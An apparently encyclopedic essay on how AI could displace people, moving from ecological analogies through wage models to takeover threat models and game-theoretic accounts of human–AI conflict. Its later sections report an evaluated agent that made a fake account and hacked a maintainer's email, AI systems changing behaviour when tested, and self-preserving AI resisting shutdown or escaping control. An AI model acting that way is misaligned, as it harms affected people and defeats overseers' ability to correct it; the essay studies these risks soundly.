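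The squirrels also show how easily an observer can mistake one mechanism for another. Ecologists call it apparent competition when one species declines as another spreads because the two share a disease or a predator. On a map, this looks the same as competition for food. The greys gain when reds die, but the virus does most of the harm, and it does so by making the reds ill rather than by reducing their food supply. A conservationist who blamed competition alone might plant more trees, which would do little for reds dying of squirrelpox.

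The outcome also depends on other species in the wood. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2021), in *Infection dynamics in ecosystems*, modelled both squirrel species with the virus, the trees and the pine marten, which preys on squirrels. In their model, changes in the woodland or the number of predators altered the outcome in many subtle ways. The red squirrel is in no danger of dying out as a species, since it lives across much of Europe and Asia. Britain still has about 160,000, three-quarters of them in Scotland.

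### Neanderthals

Neanderthals were more like modern humans than any other species that people may have displaced. They hunted many of the same animals, made tools and used fire. They had lived in Eurasia since around 400,000 years ago and probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* groups the proposed explanations into competition, interbreeding, demography and environment, and notes that several could be true together.

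The usual explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is competition with modern humans. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) used archaeological sites and simulations of past climate to work out which conditions each group could live in. They found that the two groups had used similar environments, and concluded that competition had eliminated the Neanderthals. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, exclusion requires that the two groups have similar needs and that the newcomers have an advantage. Researchers disagree about what that advantage was. *Living on the edge* lists several suggested advantages, including better technology, greater cognitive ability, a broader diet and larger social networks, but adds that some prehistorians doubt that the first modern humans in Europe were superior at all. Archaeologists have found more and more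 evidence that Neanderthals ate varied food and used symbols and complex tools.

Neanderthals were so few that they might have died out even if they had been identical to modern humans and had never competed with them. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, reached this conclusion by modelling three dangers that small populations face. Relatives have children together, which spreads harmful genes. People struggle to find partners or helpers when few others live nearby, which ecologists call an Allee effect. A chance run of deaths or a shortage of girls can also wipe out a small group.

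Physical evidence supports part of this account. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* reports unusual features in the bones of a Neanderthal family group that suggest inbreeding. Mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, also suggests that the Neanderthal population fell sharply before modern humans arrived. But small numbers don't explain the timing very well, because Neanderthals had survived hundreds of thousands of years of risk and disappeared around the time modern humans came. Competition could have made already small groups smaller, and chance events could then have killed off those that remained.

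Climate alone also doesn't easily explain when the Neanderthals died out. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate for them had been shrinking, with ups and downs, for tens of thousands of years before they vanished. But it had been about as small around 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they had survived each time. Climate may have weakened them, but the obvious difference at the last low point was that modern humans had arrived.

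A population can disappear through interbreeding, without anyone being killed or going hungry. If 1% of the parents in each generation of a Neanderthal group were modern human immigrants, and all the children did equally well, the Neanderthal share of the group's ancestry would fall to 0.99^400, or about 2%, after 400 generations (roughly 10,000 years). The group would have living descendants throughout, but they would eventually no longer be Neanderthals. In the genetic dilution model, this happens as small groups of modern humans arrive again and again. The model works best if the newcomers came from a much larger population, since otherwise the mixing would have changed them almost as much.

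DNA from living people confirms that Neanderthals and modern humans had children together, but it reveals little about how often. *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* used the estimate that people of non-African descent get 1 to 4% of their DNA from Neanderthals. In its model, the most likely explanation was an exchange of one pair of individuals about every 77 generations. Mixing that rare could hardly have absorbed the whole Neanderthal population. But much more frequent contact could also have left this little Neanderthal DNA if few of the mixed children grew up among modern humans.

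Neanderthals are the best-known candidate for a species that lost to humans in competition for the same resources. Modern humans probably contributed to their disappearance, but the evidence doesn't show that they did so by taking the Neanderthals' food. The case for competitive exclusion rests mostly on timing and on the two groups' similar ways of life, and this evidence would look much the same if modern humans had brought diseases or absorbed the surviving Neanderthals.

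### AI as an invasive species

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues write that AI systems could become "like an invasive species, with the potential to out-compete humans". Like the second species argument, the comparison rests on the newcomer's greater abilities. AI systems might think far faster than people and would have few of the reasons people have to cooperate with one another, such as expecting a favour in return. As in gradual disempowerment, people could slowly lose control without deciding to.

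*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an evolutionary argument for comparing AI to a newcomer species. Natural selection works on anything that varies and competes, and species that look after themselves usually do better than species that make sacrifices for others. Companies and armed forces compete too, so they will favour AI agents that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power. The AI agents that spread would then have little regard for humans, even if no developer wanted that.

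Invasive species support this comparison less than they seem to, because they have wiped out many species by eating or infecting them but few by out-competing them. The *Overview* also names Neanderthals and woolly mammoths as species that humans helped drive to extinction, but competition is only one possible explanation for the Neanderthals, and hunting and climate are the main suspected causes for the mammoths. Where competitors have clearly done harm, the established species have usually become scarcer and lost part of their range without dying out. That is a better precedent for Hendrycks and colleagues' other forecast, that humans would become a "displaced, second-class species", than for human extinction.

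Competitors rarely eliminate one another because each has weaknesses that leave room for the other, but an AI system that was cheaper and better than people at nearly everything might leave much less room. Outside help made the invader dangerous in Catford and colleagues' simulation, and AI systems have such help too. People build them, copy them and supply them with electricity, whether or not the systems could sustain themselves. Most native populations in the simulation recovered when the outside supply stopped, which suggests a limit to the danger. People could also cut off the supply to AI systems, as long as the systems still depended on them for it.

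A more serious weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out how humans have usually displaced other species. People reduced orangutan numbers by cutting down the forest to grow something else, not by being better at finding fruit, and biologists record this as habitat loss rather than as competition from an invasive species. The poor record of competitors is therefore weak evidence about a newcomer that can remake the whole environment for its own purposes, since it could displace the incumbents without being better at their way of life.

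If AI systems displaced people in this way, the patch model would be a closer analogy than the squirrels. It would also be more worrying, because a population in that model can pass the point of no return while it still occupies most of the remaining habitat. This analogy also has limits, because people, unlike meadow plants, can notice that their habitat is disappearing and can buy back or resettle parts of it while they still have the money and authority to act.

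## How could AI take over people's income, resources and influence without attacking them?

People have money and authority partly because companies and governments need them. Companies pay workers whose labour they can't do without, and governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence. People could then gradually lose their income, resources and influence without any AI system attacking them.

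### How people stop being needed

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions mostly produce what people want, though far from perfectly. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than their deliberate choices do. The dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. A café customer gets her coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and she can pay them because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of national output for over a century.

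AI could replace human work much more completely than earlier machines did. Looms and calculators took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do nearly all cognitive work. Companies can copy an AI system in minutes and run it all night, and they face fewer rules and taxes on it than on an employee. The expectation of automation can also speed it up. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, which will give companies another reason to automate it.

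Competition pushes organisations to hand decisions to AI. Suppose one freight company has a manager approve every route and price, while its rival lets an AI system decide. If the AI decides faster and better, the first company must copy its rival or lose customers. Governments face similar pressure from other governments, especially over defence. The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out that handing over decisions looks like success at first, because the early adopters make money and win elections. The loss of control might become clear only later, for example when a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls.

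People would also lose influence over culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, spread and respond to material themselves, which would let harmful ideas outlast the people they harmed. Before that, people are likely to face competition from other people who work with AI assistants, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can distort people's beliefs and choices.

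Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to win looser rules and public support, then automate more. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to resist them. With AI doing some of the work, it also needs fewer police officers, soldiers and officials, so fewer people could refuse an order.

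Each institution could cause relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but marginal, or absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot meet their basic needs or defend themselves.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People stay prosperous, but their share of income and decisions shrinks | People can't afford enough food, land or energy |
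| **Culture** | Human art thrives, but AI systems make and select most of what people see | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| **State** | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and carry out most policy | People can neither understand the government nor resist it |

Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous cultures in North America as a precedent for relative disempowerment. Many of their artists produce more and reach a wider audience than ever, yet these cultures have little influence over the states they live in. But this precedent has a violent history, so it illustrates the outcome better than the process that would lead to it.

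### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from outside the domestic economy, usually from oil. Such a government hardly needs to tax its citizens, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by AI revenue to become similarly unresponsive to its citizens.

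*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but exaggerates it. It claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where many citizens have comfortable incomes and generous public services but little power to change their rulers. Their situation is much closer to relative disempowerment.

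Oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy with a working tax system before it found oil, and it still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they are already in place. But even the most autocratic oil state needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries, and capable enough AI could do those jobs too. The comparison with oil may therefore understate how independent of its citizens a government could become.

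### Wages under full automation

The economic part of the argument depends on what happens to pay when machines can do almost everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as a large number of small tasks. Machines can do the simpler ones, and the boundary moves as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is:

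Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of capital (machines, computers and buildings), L is the number of workers, and A is the general level of productivity. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If L is set to 1, that comes to:

wage = (1 − Φ)²Y²/A

Automation therefore affects the wage in two ways. It raises output Y, which pushes the wage up, but it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, (1 − Φ), which pushes the wage down. Korinek and Suh start with machines able to do 61% of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per worker. If the capital stock then stays the same while automation advances, the formulas give these results, with starting output and wages set to 100:

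| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% | 131 | 36 | 18% |

When machines can do 82% of tasks, people are no longer scarce, even though no machine can do the other 18%. There are more workers than those remaining tasks require, so some workers do the same tasks as machines and earn what it would cost to have a machine do them.

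New investment can push wages back up, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. At 80% automation, wages would return to their starting level if the capital stock had grown by about 75% by then. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. When they simulated slow automation, wages rose indefinitely. When machines took over every task within 20 years, wages rose slightly and then collapsed before automation was complete. When full automation took five years, wages collapsed after about three. In a fourth simulation, many tasks were automated quickly and the harder ones only gradually, and wages collapsed but began to recover around the ninth year.

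*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is less pessimistic about pay but no more optimistic about labour's share of income. It assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power, so the cost of that computing power caps wages. If an AI that does a translator's work costs $30,000 a year to run, no employer will pay a translator more than that. People still have jobs, because each worker frees some computing power for other uses. But computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so labour's share falls towards zero.

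Average wages nevertheless end up higher in Restrepo's model than before AI. A representative group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least their old wages on average. Some workers would still lose, especially if a breakthrough suddenly automated the last task they could do. The argument also assumes computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is scarce too, workers in the AI-free zone would have to outbid AI companies for it. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of both and people would earn more from the land they own.

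A fixed supply of land is central to the most pessimistic forecast. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L now includes both human and AI workers, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while land stays fixed. Output and the rent on each acre both rise about 500-fold, but wages halve. If better technology then doubles A, wages return to their old level, but rents reach about 1,000 times their original level. A worker earning the old wage can then rent only about a thousandth as much land as before.

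In the past, starvation limited how far wages could fall. When pay dropped below what people needed to survive, the workforce shrank and pay recovered. AI workers don't eat, so the lower limit becomes the cost of the energy they use, which could be less than a person needs to live. Barnett expects technological progress to support wages for many years but to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are his own estimates, since the formula alone can't produce a date. They cover only wages, and people could still live on dividends, public support or charity.

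### When necessities outgrow income

People can become unable to afford necessities even if their incomes never fall. Suppose that a household spends 20% of its income on food, housing and energy. Companies that run AI outbid people for land and electricity, so the price of these necessities rises by 10% a year, while the household's income rises by 3%. After t years, necessities take up this share of its income:

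0.20 × (1.10/1.03)ᵗ

The share reaches 100% after about 25 years. In the table, the household's starting income is 100.

| Year | Income | Cost of necessities | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 7 | 123 | 39 | 84 |
| 10 | 134 | 52 | 83 |
| 20 | 181 | 135 | 46 |
| 25 | 209 | 217 | −7 |

For the first seven years, the household has slightly more money left each year after paying for food, housing and energy. If AI is also making entertainment and software cheaper, the household may feel noticeably better off. By year 25, its income has more than doubled, but it can no longer afford the food, housing and energy it started with. A poorer household that began by spending 40% of its income on these necessities would reach this point in 14 years.

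This example illustrates how absolute disempowerment could happen, but the result depends heavily on the growth rates. If necessities rose by 5% a year instead of 10%, they would take 84 years to absorb the household's whole income. An increase of 10% a year for 25 years would raise prices nearly elevenfold, which would normally lead people to build power stations, farm more intensively and move to smaller homes. For necessities to keep taking up more of the household's income, demand from AI would have to grow faster than these responses could offset for decades. A family that owned its house and some farmland would also be much safer than one that rented.

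In ecological terms, AI companies would lower the human carrying capacity, as habitat loss does for other species. But land and power stations could keep producing as much as ever, and people would go without because the companies had outbid them.

### Working horses

Engines displaced working horses by making them unnecessary. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Tractors were replacing them by then, and 14.5 million were left in 1940. Csorba (1959) reports in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that there were fewer than 3.4 million by 1958.

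Farmers were not hostile to horses, but a horse needed the crops from about three acres a year, and a tractor needed none. A 1943 study in the American South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. In 1915, American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres, and farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people. Farmers also gave much of the horses' pasture to cattle. The horses lost these resources because they were no longer useful, even though the tractors that replaced them did not need hay.

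At first the numbers fell largely because farmers stopped breeding replacements. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reported that only about half as many colts were born in 1924 as in 1918. Slaughter mattered more later. Between 1948 and 1958, about 40% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms were made into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, compared with 6% in 1940. A 1999 survey still counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States, where people now keep them mainly for sport and pleasure.

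Tractors replaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of at least 1.7 million farm workers. But those workers could take jobs in factories and offices, while plough horses had no other work to move to. People whose jobs AI takes over will be in the horses' position unless there is other well-paid work for them to do. Anton Korinek warns in his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* that no economic law guarantees such work. New technology created jobs in the past because human labour was still the scarce input.

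Unlike the horses that machines replaced, people have influence to lose. Horses didn't own the farms they worked on, and their owners decided whether they could breed. People start with property, votes and control over their own families, so becoming economically unnecessary would not immediately leave them as helpless as horses.

### What has happened so far

American jobs figures show no collapse in demand for workers. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that 80.7% of people of prime working age had a job. National averages like these can hide heavy losses in particular occupations.

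Other figures were weaker. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months' figures. But the economists Carbonaro quotes point to an ageing workforce and lower immigration, which would slow job growth without raising unemployment. Berger also warns against reading much into a single month.

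Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year while inflation was close to 4%, so the average hour of work bought about 1% less than before. This is weak evidence that AI is making labour less valuable. Pay might well fall behind prices if it were, but pay also fell behind prices in 2022, when hardly anyone used AI at work.

Data centres have had a clearer effect on electricity prices, though still a small one. An MIT working paper estimates that they have raised American household rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $3.40 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. People are paying more because companies want the same resource, which is the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. But a total increase of 2.1% is far below the 10%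 a year in the worked case.

The larger numbers are all projections. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. In that scenario, pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs grows faster. In the modest scenario, the differences in pay are small. Even in the extreme scenario, wages don't come close to falling below subsistence, though it covers only the next few years.

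The evidence so far fits an early stage of gradual disempowerment about as well as it fits an ordinary economy adopting a new technology. It does count against the idea that AI has already made most workers unnecessary.

### Objections and replies

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, since people also have income from investments and other sources. Even a small investment could grow enough to support a household. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. Suppose the household in the worked case earns $60,000 a year, including $1,000 from shares, and its income from the shares grows at that rate. After 25 years, the shares would bring in about $63,000 a year, easily enough for the household's necessities if their price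 still rose by only 10% a year.

But many people own no shares, and wealth from one era can matter less in the next. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Ownership also depends on enforcement by courts and police, which people might no longer control. The objection is a good reason to doubt that automation would make everyone poor, but a weaker reason to think that people would still make the decisions.

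Comparative advantage is a weaker defence. The principle is that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up the least to produce. People would therefore always have some work to do. Barnett replies that the principle doesn't guarantee any particular level of pay. Suppose an AI costs $1 an hour to run and does in that hour what takes a person ten hours. The person can find work, but nobody will pay more than 10 cents an hour for it.

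Working horses show the same problem. They kept an advantage in light work on small cotton and tobacco farms, where a tractor cost too much. In 1956 about a third of American farms still used horses or mules, but two-thirds of those farms worked them for fewer than ten days a year. The number of horses fell even though some work remained for them.

Governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds. There might be plenty to share, and *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, suggests that taxes might have less effect on AI systems' willingness to work than on people's. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on payments from a government that doesn't need their taxes have little power over it, even though it controls their income. *Position* therefore urges governments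 to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

This reply is plausible but not conclusive. Retired people in many countries live largely on public money, and governments treat them with care because they vote and because most younger people expect to retire. Depending on state payments doesn't make people powerless as long as their votes still determine who governs.

*How to Count AIs* also expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. People seem to notice early when AI affects them. Google searches for electricity prices reached a record in March 2026, and more than a tenth of searches on the subject mentioned AI, according to USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026). Even if people lost influence for a decade, they might regain it, and Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if they can't. Gradual scenarios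 also assume uninterrupted technological progress, as the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, and voters have many chances to interrupt a slow process.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that each interruption would be expensive. The more output a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind countries that don't. Voters are therefore most likely to succeed early, while politicians still depend on them and AI companies are less powerful, but the harm is also hardest to see then.

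80,000 Hours gives another reason for optimism, which is that AI systems that avoided the other dangers would help people deal with this one. An honest and capable AI adviser could warn its users that they were losing influence, but a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. The AI adviser at each freight company might correctly tell the manager both that automation weakens everyone's bargaining power in the long run and that the company should automate now because its rival will. Bands of hunters who shared a herd had the same problem, since another band could kill any animal they spared. AI advisers would help more if they could negotiate agreements between rivals and check that everyone kept to them, but people would have to want such agreements while they still had the power to enforce them.

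## When would a peaceful displacement turn into violent conflict?

A peaceful displacement could turn violent if people tried to reverse it, or if an AI system expected them to try. In an online debate about AI catastrophes, one participant argued that a newcomer only slightly stronger than the incumbents meets resistance and has to fight, whereas a far stronger one harms them as a side effect, as San Francisco's builders harmed the Xerces blue butterfly. If so, AI that improves gradually is more likely to end up in open conflict with people than a superintelligence that arrives all at once, because it passes through a period when its power is close to theirs.

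### Does the power gap predict violence?

Examples from wildlife support part of the claim. The butterfly could not resist, and nobody needed to kill it, but people often kill animals that get in the way. Farmers in Borneo kill orangutans that eat young oil palms, farmers in Africa and Asia kill elephants that trample their crops, and wardens may shoot a bear that defends its cubs near a new suburb. In each case, people took over the land first and killed the animals later, when the animals damaged crops or defended their young.

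But none of these animals is nearly as powerful as people. An orangutan can ruin a row of seedlings, but it can't threaten a plantation company. People poisoned prairie dogs, which hardly fought back, and deliberately eradicated the smallpox virus. A better predictor of deliberate killing is whether tolerating the incumbents burdens the newcomer more than removing them would. A wider power gap affects both burdens, since weaker incumbents do less damage but are also easier to kill.

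When two sides are nearly equal in power, fighting would seriously harm both, so both have a reason to avoid it. The United States and the Soviet Union were near-equals for decades, and neither attacked the other because each expected devastating retaliation. Anyone who claims that near-equals would fight therefore needs to explain why they would not settle instead.

### Christiano's two stories

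The online debate was about two scenarios that Paul Christiano published in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. Neither starts with violence.

In the first, "going out with a whimper", companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, so an AI system told to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints. An investor might grow richer on paper while her AI advisers mislead her about what her money achieves. People correct the worst of these problems at first, but eventually the systems become too complex for them to fix. The scenario includes fraud and coercion but no war, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. It is close to what Kulveit and colleagues later called gradual disempowerment.

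The second story, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to be given more to do. Testing for good behaviour might not help, since seeming well behaved would also be a good way to gain influence. Such systems would stay useful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, and would then have little reason to keep cooperating. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during some other crisis, such as a conflict between states, and probably to be very destructive.

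He also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Any attempt to respond may run into the same problem. In both versions, people have already handed over the jobs that make a takeover possible, so peaceful displacement can lead to one.

### The warning of November 2026

Christiano gave a much more urgent warning in a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions that matter on Earth and nobody could stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

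In an interview the following week, Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at closer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), and the figures are his personal judgement.

The warning describes a much faster version of the second story. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises the scenario, in which AI agents gain control of the company that built them, copy themselves out, take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the American government. People would not first spend decades losing their jobs and influence.

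Christiano gives a cause similar to the one in the first story. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's concern that training rewards AI for high scores, which it can get without really helping people. He gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person who maintained the project stood in its way, the agent created a fake user to argue for the code and hacked the maintainer's email. Nothing in this account suggests that the agent wanted to hurt the maintainer.

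A more capable system could use similar methods against a government. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that such a system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. The early stages of a takeover might therefore look like a conflict among people.

Christiano thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable. Deaths in the fighting would be direct killing, while deaths from an uninhabitable environment would be closer to a result of resource capture.

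In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that AI agents that escape human control would overthrow governments by force, because military power is much harder to seize than many people suggest. He quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a takeover by force could become possible once governments and armed forces fully depend on AI. If that dependence is necessary, even a fast takeover requires some displacement first, at least inside armies and AI companies.

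### Why two sides fight when both would lose

Wars destroy lives and resources, so two sides can usually do better by agreeing to roughly the outcome they expect from fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fail to agree.

Suppose people and an AI system are disputing resources worth 100. People would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to people and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the AI. Any division that gives people between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both sides as war.

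Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose the AI has secretly found security flaws that cut people's chance of winning to 0.3. It now expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it won't accept less. People still think their chance is 0.6, so they insist on at least 50, and the two demands add up to more than the 100 at stake. The AI could reveal the flaws to prove its strength, but people would then fix them. People can't take its word either, because a weaker AI would have reason to bluff. Safety tests may not show how strong the AI is. Christiano warns that AI systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

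A shift in power can cause a war even when both sides have full information. Suppose there are two periods, with 100 at stake in each, and people lose 10 from the damage if they fight. They would win a war now with probability 0.8, but by the second period their chance will have fallen to 0.2. A war now settles both periods and is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to people. If they wait, they can get at most 100 in the first period, and in the second the AI only has to give them what they would get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110, so people do better by fighting now even if the AI would give up everything in the first period.

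Both sides would gain if the AI also promised to leave people 60 in the second period. People would get 160 instead of 150, and the AI would get 40 instead of the 30 it could expect from war. But by then the AI would be stronger, and nobody could make it keep the promise.

In gradual disempowerment, people grow weaker relative to AI, so they would do best to act early. They could do this without violence, by banning a use of AI or switching systems off. But they would have to foresee the decline, which could be hard if its first years look like success.

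An AI system could also expect to grow weaker. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) points out that a system that wants to preserve itself, and knows a newer version will replace it, may have reason to act quickly even if its plan might fail. Conflict is especially likely if people and the AI each expect their own position to weaken over time.

### Would legal rights for AI keep the peace?

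Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law makes conflict more likely because it treats AI systems as property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals only partly match its own, and the system has good reason to resist. They focus on moderately powerful AI because people can switch off a weak system, and a very strong one may have nothing to fear from humans. This fits the claim that conflict tends to arise between parties of similar power.

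In the model, each side can attack or ignore the other. A human "attack" includes shutting a system down or retraining it, which people might see as routine maintenance. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. People face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down.

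Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. In their example, under this right, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

This peace is fragile. The right must be worth more than 1,000 to the AI and still leave people with more than 3,000, which is possible only if a one-sided attack was originally worth more than 4,000. The AI may also doubt that people will keep respecting a right that costs them money.

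They therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Contracts help because they make cheating unprofitable. In one of their examples, an honest buyer gets 3, while a buyer who takes goods without paying gets 5 if the seller can't sue and 2 if the seller can. No court could enforce a single contract not to start a war, because the losing side might not survive to sue. But billions of ordinary trades could make peace worth more than anything either side could seize.

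How long the peace lasts depends on how long the AI needs what people sell. In the table, the AI gains an extra 2,000 by attacking people who are at peace. Suppose that trade with them is worth 100 a year to it. An AI that expects to trade for 40 years would gain 4,000 from trade, so it would do better to keep the peace. An AI that expects robots to replace people within ten years would gain at most 1,000, so it would do better to attack. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an AI that expected people to attack would do better to attack too, even with 40 years of trade ahead.

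Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements last while neither side can be sure of winning, and that a self-preserving AI would probably keep one only until it was able to take over. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep human work useful long after AI surpassed people at everything. But if that work is worth only pennies, keeping it gives an AI little reason not to attack.

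Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. Their model also treats humanity and AI as single players, although people would probably end up on both sides. An AI with property rights can legally buy up land and power stations, so the rights that reduce the risk of war could also speed up resource capture.

### Would AI cooperate with people or avoid them?

Some critics think even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. They point out species with conflicting interests that often live side by side. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers move away from jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them.

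The critics add that greater ability makes it easier to eliminate a rival but also easier to avoid or trade with one. An AI that needed electricity might find a new source instead of fighting for the existing supply. It could also negotiate with people, an option people don't have with ants.

This is a good reason not to assume that a powerful AI would attack. But the number of peaceful relationships in nature is weak evidence about AI, because people leave most species alone only when they aren't competing for the same things. Developers are building AI to do people's work, which puts it in direct competition with people, as Bengio and colleagues note. Being ignored doesn't protect a species either, as the extinction of the Xerces blue showed. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt deliberate war than to doubt displacement.

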